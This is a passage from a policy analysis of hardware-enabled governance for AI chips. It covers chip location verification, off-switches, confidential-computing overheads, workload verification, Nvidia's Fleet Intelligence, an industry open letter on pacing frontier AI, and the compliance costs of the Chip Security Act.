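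The plan also gives critics some reason to fear that mandates will grow. Until other countries held signing keys, an American company or agency would probably control the updates and could switch on a dormant restriction without anyone else's approval. Sharing the keys from the first shipment would prevent this, but the plan introduces international oversight late.

Any agreement would also have to survive the temptation to cheat that a prisoner's dilemma creates. Petrie and colleagues think that fear of the technology can outweigh it. In their model an agreement holds under three conditions:

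- Detection is quick enough that a cheat has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race.
- Governments put the chance of catastrophe from uncoordinated development at 10 per cent or more.
- They do not think winning would be 1.5 or more times as good as the existing balance of power.

A rough calculation that values the existing balance at 1, victory at 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe at 0 gives almost the same boundary. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 75 per cent chance of victory otherwise, cheating is worth 0.90 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is about the same as staying in. If a government thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 1 per cent, cheating is worth 1.11 and it has a reason to leave. So the hardware can help governments that already fear catastrophe, but it won't persuade others to stay in.

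### Slowing down on purpose

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists. The signatories highlighted by software developer Simon Willison include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

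In an open letter, frontier lab employees say that society may need the option to buy time to address new risks and strengthen oversight. They say every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and the tools for pacing the whole frontier do not yet exist. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop them. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that they are asking to prepare for future coordination, not to change the pace now. Fortune (2026) finds the wording careful and slightly vague.

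The request mentions neither China nor chips. The signatories' view of acting alone is close to that of people who make the handicap objection, since they think nobody slows down because of pressure from rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar view among the industry's leaders, who increasingly think that a slowdown may be necessary but that no lab can risk going first.

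Supporters of starting with Western chips disagree with the objectors about what counts as a loss. The objectors measure the West's position relative to China, which leaves out dangers that both sides share. If AI development could end in disaster for everyone, a delay that lowers the risk may be worth losing some of the West's lead. How much of the lead it is worth depends on whether China slows down too. If the West leads by six months and pauses for nine while China continues, Chinese developers will be ahead for the last three months, and the pause will have delayed the most advanced AI by six months at most.

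Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, returned to the subject in September 2026 with an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His company also wants to stay ahead of China. Its paper on two scenarios for 2028 argues that democracies must lead in AI, that they hold a substantial lead in computing power, and that their main task is to avoid wasting that lead by making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Pacing AI development can be compatible with staying ahead, because a country with a long lead can slow down for a while before a rival overtakes it. But a burdensome mandate on Western chips alone would use up time that the West might later want for a deliberate pause.

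Overhead would be a poor way to slow AI development, because it delays every training run whether or not safety researchers can use the extra time. A better reason for someone who favours pacing to want governance features is that they might let each government check that the other had slowed down. The signatories do not make that argument in their request, and signing it did not commit anyone to a chip mandate.

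### Where the answers conflict

The pacing signatories want to be able to slow things down, which advocates of verified exports promise won't happen. A location law will be easier to pass if the check it requires cannot affect a chip's performance, but such a check cannot hold a developer to a limit on training. It could still help governments locate the world's AI chips, which they would need to do before trusting any such limit.

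Verified exports are also meant to increase sales. The Foundation for American Innovation hopes for the "aggressive diffusion" of American AI technology. More chips in more countries would tend to speed up AI development, which is hard to combine with pacing unless the extra chips come with some way to limit their use.

Petrie and colleagues need Chinese engineers to accept the hardware as neutral, but they also recommend that governments write location verification and tamper responses into export rules. Using the technology against real smugglers would improve it, but Beijing would first encounter it as an American tool for keeping chips out of China. In 2025, Chinese regulators were already investigating Nvidia's H20 for suspected tracking. A separate open design might avoid the association with export controls, though it would lose some of the demand that is supposed to pay for the early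 versions.

CNAS hopes to use the same mechanisms first for export control and later for international limits on AI training. The plan is coherent, but it makes reassuring Nvidia's customers awkward. If supporters promise that a location check will never slow a chip while hoping it leads to enforceable limits on training, they give critics good evidence that the mandate is meant to expand.

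## How much computing power the features use

The overhead ranges from almost nothing to most of a training run's computing power, depending on the feature, so a single figure for all "governance features" would mean very little. A location check requires a chip to sign a short message a few times a day. Confidential computing can slow every data transfer between chips, and large training runs transfer data constantly.

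Engineers also describe the same slowdown either as a 25 per cent increase in running time or as a 20 per cent overhead, because the extra time is 20 per cent of the new total. A critic will naturally quote the larger number.

### Location verification

In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that a location check relies on "landmark" servers, which are machines at known places. For example, a landmark server in Singapore could help check an exporter's claim that a chip is across the water in Johor, at the southern tip of Malaysia.

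1. The server picks a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature. The number is new each time, so a smuggler cannot replay an old reply.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks that the signature came from that particular chip.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

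If the reply takes 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back at about 200,000 kilometres a second (200,000 × 0.006 ÷ 2). The real distance is probably much shorter, since the chip and the network equipment used up some of that time. The server counts all of it as travel because the owner could misreport the rest. A cautious official might also allow for a radio link, which carries signals at nearly 300,000 kilometres a second and would raise the limit to 900 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip could not be there under either limit.

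The computing work is tiny. Suppose twelve servers each challenge the chip four times a day, and the chip stops everything else for a tenth of a second each time. It would lose 4.8 seconds a day, or about 0.006 per cent of its time.

That calculation treats the chip as working alone. If 10,000 chips were training a model in step and each paused at a different moment, the pauses would add up to 48,000 seconds, or more than 13 hours a day. A competent engineer would not build the check that way. Nvidia's chips contain small control processors that can handle messages while the main circuits keep calculating, and the overhead is negligible only if the check uses something like them. Transformer also reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100, but the 0.006 per cent figure is calculated from assumed times, not measured.

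### Licences and off-switches

A licensing system has to be able to stop the chip, so it needs circuits that the chip cannot work without. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes placing thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Each block controls a minor but essential operation, such as sending data left or right at a junction. It also keeps an allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on.

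To fill the allowance, the block produces a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authority. The authority signs the number and returns it as a licence. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance. Each operation uses some of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left. Someone who stole the chip would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

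The signature check accounts for most of a block's size. Petrie estimates that it needs about 9,000 logic gates, which at four transistors each comes to nearly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. This is a design estimate, and the loss of computing work could be smaller, because a designer could make the chip slightly bigger and keep all its arithmetic circuits. If there was no room for that, removing 0.5 per cent of those circuits would reduce the chip's computing work by roughly 0.5 per cent.

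The blocks check licences themselves, so the checks don't use the arithmetic circuits. If each of 10,000 blocks renewed its licence twice a day, and each renewal took about 80 bytes for the random number and signature together, the chip would exchange only 1.6 megabytes a day.

The position of the blocks matters more, because a chip can only run as fast as its slowest chain of circuits, and a block added to that chain would slow the whole chip. Petrie would put the blocks on faster chains, where the added delay should not slow the chip. But engineers would need a detailed chip design to know whether it has enough such places.

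Mistakes could waste more computing time than the features use in normal operation. If a missing licence stopped a training run for one hour a month, the run would lose about 0.14 per cent of its computing time (1 ÷ 720), even if the licences themselves used no computing power. Licences that last several days would give the owner time to fix a broken connection.

An off-switch could also slow a chip instead of stopping it. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, describe four circuits that do this by restricting a chip's use of its memory. On a simulated Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, three of them need 5,120, 10,400 and 10,680 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), and the fourth needs none. Even at a generous 40 transistors per flip-flop, all four together would use about a million of the A100's 54 billion transistors,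 plus some ordinary logic. The circuits are meant to leave the chip at full speed until someone triggers them, so they should use almost no computing power before then, though this is a design aim rather than a test result.

### Confidential computing on a single chip

The evidence on confidential computing is much better, because Nvidia already sells it on its Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and its newer Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300). Customers use it to hide their data from cloud companies, and a government might require it for workload checks.

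Confidential mode has almost no effect on the speed of the chip's arithmetic. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that a B300 chip multiplied large grids of numbers at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed with the mode on. The delays come when data or commands enter or leave the chip, because the system has to encrypt them. Each transfer between the AI chip and the server's main processor has a fixed set-up time, so a thousand small transfers take far longer than one large one. Transfers that would normally overlap also tend to run one after another. The slowdown therefore depends on how often a task moves data or commands on or off the chip.

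Most of the tests measure inference, running a finished model to answer requests. Wang, Waqas and Smith of Anonym, part of Mozilla, tested one H100 in a cloud data centre for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Confidential mode cut the output of Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, by 15.0 per cent, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens (pieces of words) a second. It cut the output of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters, by 17.5 per cent.

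Wang and colleagues give these losses as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide by the lower output of confidential mode. Users also waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first word of an answer. Under heavy load, the larger model reached its maximum output with about 32 requests in progress in confidential mode, compared with about 40 in normal mode. A company that measured the overhead under light load could therefore buy too few chips to meet peak demand.

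On a single B300, Yin and Wang found overheads of between 1.1 and 27.6 per cent:

- A 120-billion-parameter model lost 1.1 per cent, but it was receiving only about 1.2 requests a second. The chip had enough spare time to absorb most of the delay.
- Two busy models of about 30 billion parameters lost 13 and 14 per cent.
- Two busy "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, lost 25 and 28 per cent. These models make more small transfers at each step.

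Newer chips can increase the relative loss. With the usual software settings, a 27-billion-parameter model lost about 11 per cent on an H200 and 21 per cent on a B300. The B300 computes faster, but the encrypted transfers take about as long as on the H200, so they take up a larger share of the time.

Software settings make a large difference to how much confidential mode slows a chip. When Yin and Wang changed one scheduling setting on the B300, the chip produced 4,104 tokens a second in confidential mode and 4,153 in normal mode, a loss of only about 1 per cent. But a company running in normal mode would keep the usual setting, which produced 4,522 tokens a second. Compared with that, confidential mode was still 9 per cent slower. These figures come from single runs on borrowed hardware, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any one of them.

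*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports an even wider range on the B200. An 8-billion-parameter model lost 34 to 39 per cent with a standard version of a popular serving program. With modified software, a 72-billion-parameter model lost almost nothing as the load increased. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the same model had a median loss of 1.2 per cent and a worst loss of 6.5 per cent. The paper's headline figure of "under 1%" is fair for the test of increasing load but too low for the test of prompt and answer lengths.

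They also tested inference with one large model spread across several chips in the same server. A 229-billion-parameter model lost about 3 per cent on eight B200s and 1.5 per cent on four. With short answers the loss on eight chips rose to 14 per cent. The chips have to exchange a lot of data while they process the prompt, and this exchange is a larger part of the total work when the answer is short.

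Yin and Wang work at Phala, and Asad and Grunseid at Confidential.ai. Both companies have a commercial interest in making the overhead of confidential computing look low, though they are also likely to know how to run it well. Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia found similarly low losses, but that is a vendor's figure for its own product. A skilled team can probably get the overhead of inference down to a few per cent, while a company that simply turns the feature on might lose 10 to 40 per cent.

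### Training across many chips

In the most common form of multi-chip training, each chip has its own copy of the model and works on different examples. The chips then combine their proposed changes to the model so that all the copies stay identical. They usually pass the changes around a ring in pieces, and confidential computing requires encrypting and decrypting each piece every time it moves between chips.

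Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that with *n* chips and *k* exchanges in each training step, every chip must perform 4*k*(*n* − 1) of these operations per step. GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, needs 142 exchanges a step, so on four chips each chip must perform 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations. ResNet-50, a small image-recognition model, needs only 60 operations.

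Across six models on four chips, each training step took 8.68 times as long on average. GPT-2-XL took 41.6 times as long, so it did almost 98 per cent less computing in the same time. Sending the same data in fewer, larger pieces reduced the slowdown to 3.03 times, which is still a loss of 67 per cent.

These numbers are uncertain evidence against a mandate. Nvidia had not yet released the software needed for confidential training across several chips, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs to imitate it. The imitation matched a real H100 well for language models, but that test used only one chip, so it could not show how fast Nvidia's hardware would encrypt data travelling between chips. GPT-2-XL was also an unfavourable case, because each chip processed one example at a time and so had little arithmetic to do between exchanges.

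Asad and Grunseid later tested Nvidia's own encryption on eight B200s in a single server:

- **A conventional model with 41 billion parameters:** each step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, an overhead of 11.7 per cent.
- **A mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters:** each step took 2.40 seconds instead of 2.16, an overhead of 10.0 per cent.
- **The 41-billion-parameter model using 8-bit numbers:** each step took 18.0 seconds instead of 14.5, an overhead of 19.4 per cent.

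The paper's summary figure, that training takes "10 to 13%" longer, leaves out the 8-bit test. That test is hard to interpret, because developers use 8-bit numbers to save time and this run was slower than the 16-bit one even without encryption. The direction of the result still makes sense, because if developers speed up the arithmetic but not the encrypted communication, the communication takes up a larger share of each step.

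Much of the loss comes from the links between the chips. Encryption slowed these links by 11 to 18 per cent in most of the tests, and very small messages took about four times as long to arrive. These losses are far smaller than the ones Lee and colleagues found, so Nvidia's built-in encryption is probably much faster than their imitation of it. But the two papers also used different models and divided up the work differently, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the hardware.

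How confidential mode affects training across many servers matters more for the race with China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of the number of chips used to train a frontier model. At eight chips to a server, that is more than 12,500 servers. In normal mode, a chip can send data straight to its server's network card. Confidential mode blocks this, so data sent between two servers has to go through the main processors of both. Asad and Grunseid describe the problem but did not measure it.

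The detour could slow training considerably. Yin and Wang found that a B300's connection to its server's main processor ran at about a fifth of its normal speed in confidential mode, 11 gigabytes a second instead of 55. In an invented example, a training step has 10 seconds of arithmetic and 1 second of waiting for other servers. If the waiting also became five times as long, the step would take 15 seconds instead of 11, and the extra 4 seconds would be an overhead of 27 per cent of the longer step. Developers could overlap some of the extra waiting with other work, but the example shows why the 10 to 12 per cent overhead measured inside one server isn't a safe estimate for a frontier training run.

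### Workload verification and guarantee processors

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of computing workloads among unsolved technical problems. Any estimate of its overhead therefore depends on choices that nobody has settled. Logging the work, re-running samples of it and inspecting network traffic would each affect training differently, and their overheads would add up if a mandate required all three.

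**Logging.** A chip would record the state of the model at regular intervals and sign a short fingerprint of it, so that the developer could not change the record afterwards. Most of the overhead would probably come from copying the data out of the chip. If a model with a trillion parameters and 16 bytes of stored data for each one were spread across 10,000 chips, each chip would have to copy 1.6 gigabytes. This would take 0.16 seconds at the 10 gigabytes a second that Asad and Grunseid measured in confidential mode. Copying every ten minutes would therefore take up about 0.03 per cent of the chips' time, even if they stopped work for each copy. Developers already save copies of their models in case of a breakdown, so some of this work would not be extra.

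The overhead of **re-running samples** is the share of the run that the inspector repeats. Suppose a run has 10,000 equal parts and the developer has lied about 100 of them. An inspector who repeats 300 parts adds 3 per cent to the computing power used and has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one lie (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Repeating 100 parts adds 1 per cent, but the chance falls to 63 per cent.

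Checking a larger run can take a smaller share of its computing power. If the run had 100,000 parts of the same size and the developer had lied about 1 per cent of them, the same 300 checks would use only 0.3 per cent of the run's computing power. If the developer had lied about fewer parts, the inspector would have to repeat more of them to have the same chance of finding a lie. Chips that add the same numbers in a different order can also get slightly different answers, so an honest run may not match the inspector's repeat exactly. Forcing the chips to follow a fixed order makes the comparison easier but can slow the original training run.

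**Inspecting network traffic.** The inspection device needs access to the data that chips send to one another. If it receives only a copy, the training run need not wait for it. If it has to approve the data before they go through, any delay holds up every chip waiting for them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between chips to show which ones are working together, and possibly to limit how many can do so. The closest real measurement comes from training on eight B200s in 16-bit form, where encryption reduced performance by 10 to 12 per cent. Interpreting the traffic as well would take more computation, although dedicated hardware might keep up.

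A guarantee processor could do all these jobs. The preferred design in *Part II*, the technical volume of Petrie and Aarne's (2025) proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, puts this processor directly in the path of data entering and leaving the AI chip. One way to do this is to replace the network card with a modified one. The guarantee processor does its own calculations, so it uses none of the AI chip's arithmetic capacity. Its overhead would come from delaying data and using electricity. In a data centre at its power limit, adding a 20-watt guarantee processor to every 1,000-watt chip would reduce the number of chips that could run by about 2 per cent.

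Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with high-level support. These figures are limits on what buyers might tolerate, not estimates of the overhead a guarantee processor would add, and they cover money as well as computing power.

Some of the features could also conflict. A guarantee processor plugged into a spare slot might read the AI chip's memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia's current confidential mode blocks other companies' devices from doing so. If a mandate required both, Nvidia would have to change how the mode works. Adding up the separate overheads of such features would be misleading, because they might not run together at all.

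### Comparing the evidence

None of the measurements comes from a frontier-scale training run. The largest tests on real confidential-computing hardware used eight chips, and the figures for location checks, licences, logging and re-running samples are calculations or design estimates. The results for confidential inference are a better guide to large deployments than those for training, because a company can often serve more users by adding separate groups of chips that hardly communicate, while frontier training is harder to split up this way.

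| Feature | Overhead | Workload tested | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | About 0.006% | None; assumes 48 pauses of 0.1 seconds a day | Calculation; the H100 demonstration shows only that it works |
| Licences with 10,000 security blocks | Up to about 0.5% if the blocks replace arithmetic circuits | None | Calculation from Petrie's estimate of chip area |
| Throttling circuits when idle | Close to zero, by design | Simulated A100 | Area estimate from Ma and colleagues; idle speed is an aim |
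| Confidential inference, one H100 | 15.0–17.5% | Models of 7 and 30 billion parameters | Measurement by Wang and colleagues |
| Confidential inference, one B300 | 1.1–27.6% | Models of 26 to 120 billion parameters | Company measurement, single runs, by Yin and Wang |
| Confidential inference, one B200 | About 1% tuned; 34–39% with standard software | Models of 72 and 8 billion parameters respectively | Company measurement by Asad and Grunseid |
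| Confidential inference, eight B200s | About 3%; 14% for short answers | Model of 229 billion parameters | Company measurement by Asad and Grunseid |
| Confidential training, four chips | 67% tuned; 98% untuned | GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion parameters | Imitation of the encryption by Lee and colleagues |
| Confidential training, eight B200s | 10–12%; 19% with 8-bit numbers | Models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | Company measurement by Asad and Grunseid |
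| Confidential training across servers | 27% in the example | None | Calculation from invented step times |
| Logging | About 0.03% | None; assumes a trillion parameters and 10,000 chips | Calculation |
| Re-running samples | 1–3% | None; assumes lies in 1% of the run | Calculation; leaves out the cost of making results match |
| Inspecting network traffic | Perhaps similar to encrypted training, 10–12% | None | Loose comparison with a different task |
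| Guarantee processor | About 2% for electricity, plus any delay to data | None; assumes 20 watts per chip | Calculation; the delay depends on the design |

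## Redesign delays, compliance work and who pays for them

A location check that takes up 0.006 per cent of a chip's time could still be expensive if it delayed the chip's release by three months. Critics of the Chip Security Act had reason to fear such a delay because its original text, in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), allowed only 180 days to comply. According to Transformer, critics replied that major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years. If a location check needed such changes, Nvidia would have had to stop exporting its advanced chips for at least 18 months while it redesigned them.

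### Firmware and new silicon

New circuits take years because designers have to settle the layout of billions of transistors before a factory can make the first samples, and the samples take months to make. If they contain a mistake, the factory may have to start again. Firmware is a program, so engineers can write it after the chip is finished, send it to chips already in data centres, and correct mistakes with another update.

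A location check needs a secret key unique to the chip, somewhere safe to keep it, and a processor that can sign a message. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, found that Nvidia's and AMD's chips already contained security modules that could probably meet these needs after a firmware update. James Petrie, who designed the off-switches in the previous section and once worked on firmware at Intel, agreed. "I don't think it would be that much work for them to do," he said of Nvidia in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Petrie is not neutral, because he wants governments to use such features, but the prototype on Nvidia's H100 supports his view.

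Some work remains outside the chip. A later memo with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven academics. It explains that most AI chips cannot run the exchange with a landmark server alone, so the ordinary processor in the same machine has to pass on the signed messages. This requires another program but no new chips.

Unlike a location check, licences and off-switches would require new chip designs. O'Gara and colleagues describe licensing as a feature of future chips, and Petrie's security blocks are new circuits. According to AI Frontiers, geofencing may also need more extensive changes to be secure. Two to three years is a reasonable estimate for these features, and CNAS gives a similar range of 18 months to four years for its security module. The critics wrongly applied the timetable for new silicon to a location check.

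They were still right that 180 days was too short. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a location check could take as little as six months to introduce. The original bill's deadline was slightly shorter than that, so it left no time for delays even if this optimistic estimate was correct.

The current one-year deadline is more realistic, although companies would not have the full year to prepare. Under Huizenga's June 2026 text, a company that waited for the proposed rules on day 270 would have 95 days before the duty had to be in place. It could start earlier by guessing what the rules would contain, or rely at first on audits, which need no engineering.

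A later requirement for new hardware could cause a real delay. The Secretary may impose such a requirement up to two years after completing a study, which is barely enough time for a major redesign. If the Secretary announced it halfway through the development of a new chip, Nvidia might have to choose between delaying the chip and selling it without the feature where the law allowed.

### A chip that arrives three months late

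Suppose American developers have 10 units of computing capacity and spend the same amount on chips each quarter. That amount buys 2 units of capacity with new-generation chips, but only 1 with old ones. If the new chip arrives on time, they have 12 units at the end of the first quarter. If it arrives three months late, they have 11, about 8 per cent less (1 ÷ 12).

They buy the new chip from the second quarter onwards in either case. The last column shows what happens if the new chip arrives on time but has a feature with a 5 per cent overhead.

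| End of quarter | New chip on time | Three months late | On time, with 5% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 14 | 13 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 16 | 15 | 15.7 |
| 4 | 18 | 17 | 17.6 |

The delay reduces developers' capacity more than the overhead does in every quarter, because it affects half of the capacity they would have bought in the first three months, while the overhead removes only a twentieth of what the new chips can do. Across the four rows, developers lose 4 units to the delay and 1 unit to the overhead, so the overhead would have to be 20 per cent to cause the same loss in the first year.

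The loss from the delay shrinks as a share of the total, from 8 per cent to less than 6 per cent by the end of the year. The loss from overhead grows as developers buy more of the new chips. But at this rate the cumulative loss from a 5 per cent overhead would take 19 quarters, or almost five years, to match that from the delay. By then many of the chips would be due for replacement.

A modest risk of delay can therefore matter more than a feature's effect on speed. If a mandate for new circuits had a one-in-five chance of delaying a chip by three months, the expected loss at the end of the first quarter would be 0.2 units, or about 1.7 per cent. By comparison, Petrie's security blocks might take up 0.5 per cent of a chip's transistors.

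The example depends on the new chip giving twice as much computing power for the same money, and on the next generation arriving on schedule. If one delay pushed back every later chip, developers would fall behind again each time a new generation was due. But engineers often miss launch dates for other reasons, and a feature that was ready before the rest of the chip wouldn't delay the launch.

Under an export-only law, firmware for a location check need not delay a launch in the United States, because Nvidia could sell the new chip to American data centres while it finished the firmware for foreign customers. If American buyers wanted more chips than Nvidia could make, they might also get some of those it could not yet export. The kind of delay shown in the table would happen only if a mandate affected the hardware of every chip, either because the law covered them all or because Nvidia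 chose to sell the same design everywhere.

### The price of a location check

IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It assumed the scheme would need at most several dozen landmark servers, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. IAPS called these server costs "extremely tentative".

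IAPS's scheme could work with so few servers because officials only need to know that a chip is outside China. In its example, a chip in Tokyo responds to a server in Osaka fast enough to be at most 933 kilometres away, which makes a location in China implausible. A chip in Shanghai responds more slowly and could be up to 4,848 kilometres away, so officials cannot rule out China and have a reason to investigate. One server can therefore rule out China for chips across a wide area, though places close to China need more servers.

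By IAPS's figures, 36 servers would cost between $270,000 and $810,000 over three years. If the whole scheme cost $1 million, between $190,000 and $730,000 would be left for programming. The Congressional Budget Office expects an extra employee at the Bureau of Industry and Security to cost $240,000 a year, so the remainder would pay for roughly one to three years of one person's work. That might be enough for a working program, since a small team built the H100 prototype in a few weeks, but not for a product that Nvidia had to test on several generations of chips and support in data centres around the world.

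Transformer attributes some higher estimates to IAPS, with the firmware update alone costing less than $1 million and 100 to 500 new servers costing about $25,000 a year each. The servers would then cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year in total. The higher number of servers is plausible if officials want precise locations. According to the memo *Location Verification for AI Chips*, researchers located machines to within about 100 kilometres using 80 landmarks in Europe, and about as precisely in the United States using 450. Renting capacity from cloud companies could be cheaper, and the H100 demonstration used Google's servers.

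Even the highest of these bills would be tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue, which Fortune reported was $96.2 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026. At that rate, Nvidia takes in $12.5 million in about 17 minutes. If the servers cost ten times the estimate, they would still take up about 0.03 per cent of its yearly revenue.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has since built much of what a location mandate would require. Its Fleet Intelligence software, announced in 2025, became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid. Customers install the read-only program on their own servers.

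Customers get useful diagnostics in return. According to Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, the tool also detects sudden jumps in power use, overheating and poor connections between chips. An operator can view all its chips together, those at one site or those in a single server. The service is free for companies that own, operate or rent data-centre GPUs, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). An honest operator might therefore install it even if the law didn't require it.

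In November 2026 Nvidia began to make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory. New cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require the software at all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). These companies are to use the software to show American export inspectors which chips they have and where the chips are.

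This is strong evidence that location tracking does not need new silicon. The software works with Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were on sale long before the bill, as well as with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Nvidia released the tool to all customers about a year after the bill was introduced, which suggests that the Act's present deadline is much more realistic than the original 180 days. The comparison is rough, because Nvidia had no legal deadline and might have moved faster with one.

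Nvidia says the tool covers 100,000 GPUs. That is far more than any prototype has been tested on, but O'Gara and colleagues give about the same number for a single frontier training run. Nvidia sells chips to many operators. Those already using the software mostly chose to, and they had little reason to cheat.

The program would be much less reliable against a smuggler because it runs on a server that the customer controls, so a dishonest customer could switch it off or alter what it sends. TecnoAndroid reports that the tool can use attestation to confirm the identity of Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not Hopper chips. A faked report from an H100, which is a Hopper chip, might therefore be easier to pass off as real. Attestation also doesn't prove where a chip is. A genuine chip in China could send its signed replies through a server in Malaysia and appear to be there, and Nvidia would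 need to measure the delay to notice. Exame cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that Nvidia's technology could estimate a chip's country from reply times, but Nvidia has not said exactly how it will check locations during audits.

Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but American prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors, according to Exame. Using software and inspections together would make cheating harder, because a smuggler would need both replicas that fool inspectors and believable replies from the chips that had been moved.

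The software also hasn't operated under a law with penalties. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce its rule or what it will do to a customer who breaks it, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Nvidia can make an exception for a good customer with a broken connection, or drop the requirement. A company that broke the Chip Security Act could face civil or criminal penalties, because Huizenga's text treats a breach as a violation of the main American export-control law.

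### Compliance work

Legal liability makes false alarms expensive. A system that checks 100,000 chips four times a day and wrongly fails one check in 10,000 would raise 40 false alarms a day. The interview-based memo recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before treating a chip as suspicious, which would remove most alarms caused by brief network trouble. A week-long fault at one data centre could still make thousands of compliant chips look suspicious at once. Huizenga's text lets the final rule require reports of failed checks after a reasonable time to investigate or repair the mechanism, so somebody would have to do that work and record it.

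Operators would also need to let the checks through data centre firewalls, which usually block messages from unknown servers, without opening a route for attackers. Under Huizenga's text, the Secretary could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and demand the necessary information from companies across the supply chain. A company working in several countries might also need legal advice on whether local data laws allowed the checks.

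No published estimate covers all of this. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the Bureau would spend an extra $12 million through 2031, all of it on pay for ten more employees. It also concludes that the Act's mandate on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold above which federal law treats such a mandate as large. That estimate covers companies that need no licence but must answer the Bureau's questions. Nobody has a right to an export licence, so the Office does not count new licence conditions as mandates. The estimate therefore leaves out most of Nvidia's costs and is not the Act's full cost to industry.

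Staff time could easily cost more than the servers. If 500 foreign operators each spent a quarter of one employee's time on the checks, and a full-time employee cost $100,000 a year, the annual total would be $12.5 million. That equals the highest server bill, before counting Nvidia's own staff.

Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems in Asia, says he has already seen honest customers in Malaysia face "an entirely new layer of compliance". He told Martin that the work was time-consuming and might slow down business. He was complaining about the Commerce Department's November 2026 rules, not location checks, and was happy to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. For a reseller like his, a location check could reduce total compliance work, but only if officials accepted it in place of some other paperwork.

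Nvidia is also hiring a chief compliance officer and setting up a team to assess the security risks of its products and customers, TechRadar reports. These jobs follow a smuggling scandal and cover all the export controls Nvidia faces, so their cost is a poor guide to how much a location mandate would add to Nvidia's costs.

### Who pays

| | Export-only location mandate | Universal mandate with new hardware |
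|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Firmware, customer support, legal liability and perhaps landmark servers | Chip redesign and any extra parts, as well as support and liability |
| Foreign cloud operator | Installation, network changes, records and audits | Similar work, plus overhead and possibly later or dearer chips |
| American developer renting abroad | Possibly higher rent or a longer wait for capacity | Overhead, and possibly higher rent and later chips |
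| American developer at home | Nothing directly | Overhead, compliance work and possibly later or dearer chips |

The chipmaker would probably absorb most of the cost of a location check. Writing firmware costs the same whether Nvidia sells one chip or a million, so the expense gives it little reason to raise its prices, which already depend on what buyers will pay. Even if Nvidia passed on a $12.5 million server bill, that would add only $12.50 a chip across a million exported chips. The cost of an extra part in every chip, such as a guarantee processor, grows with sales, so Nvidia would have more reason to pass some of it on to its customers.

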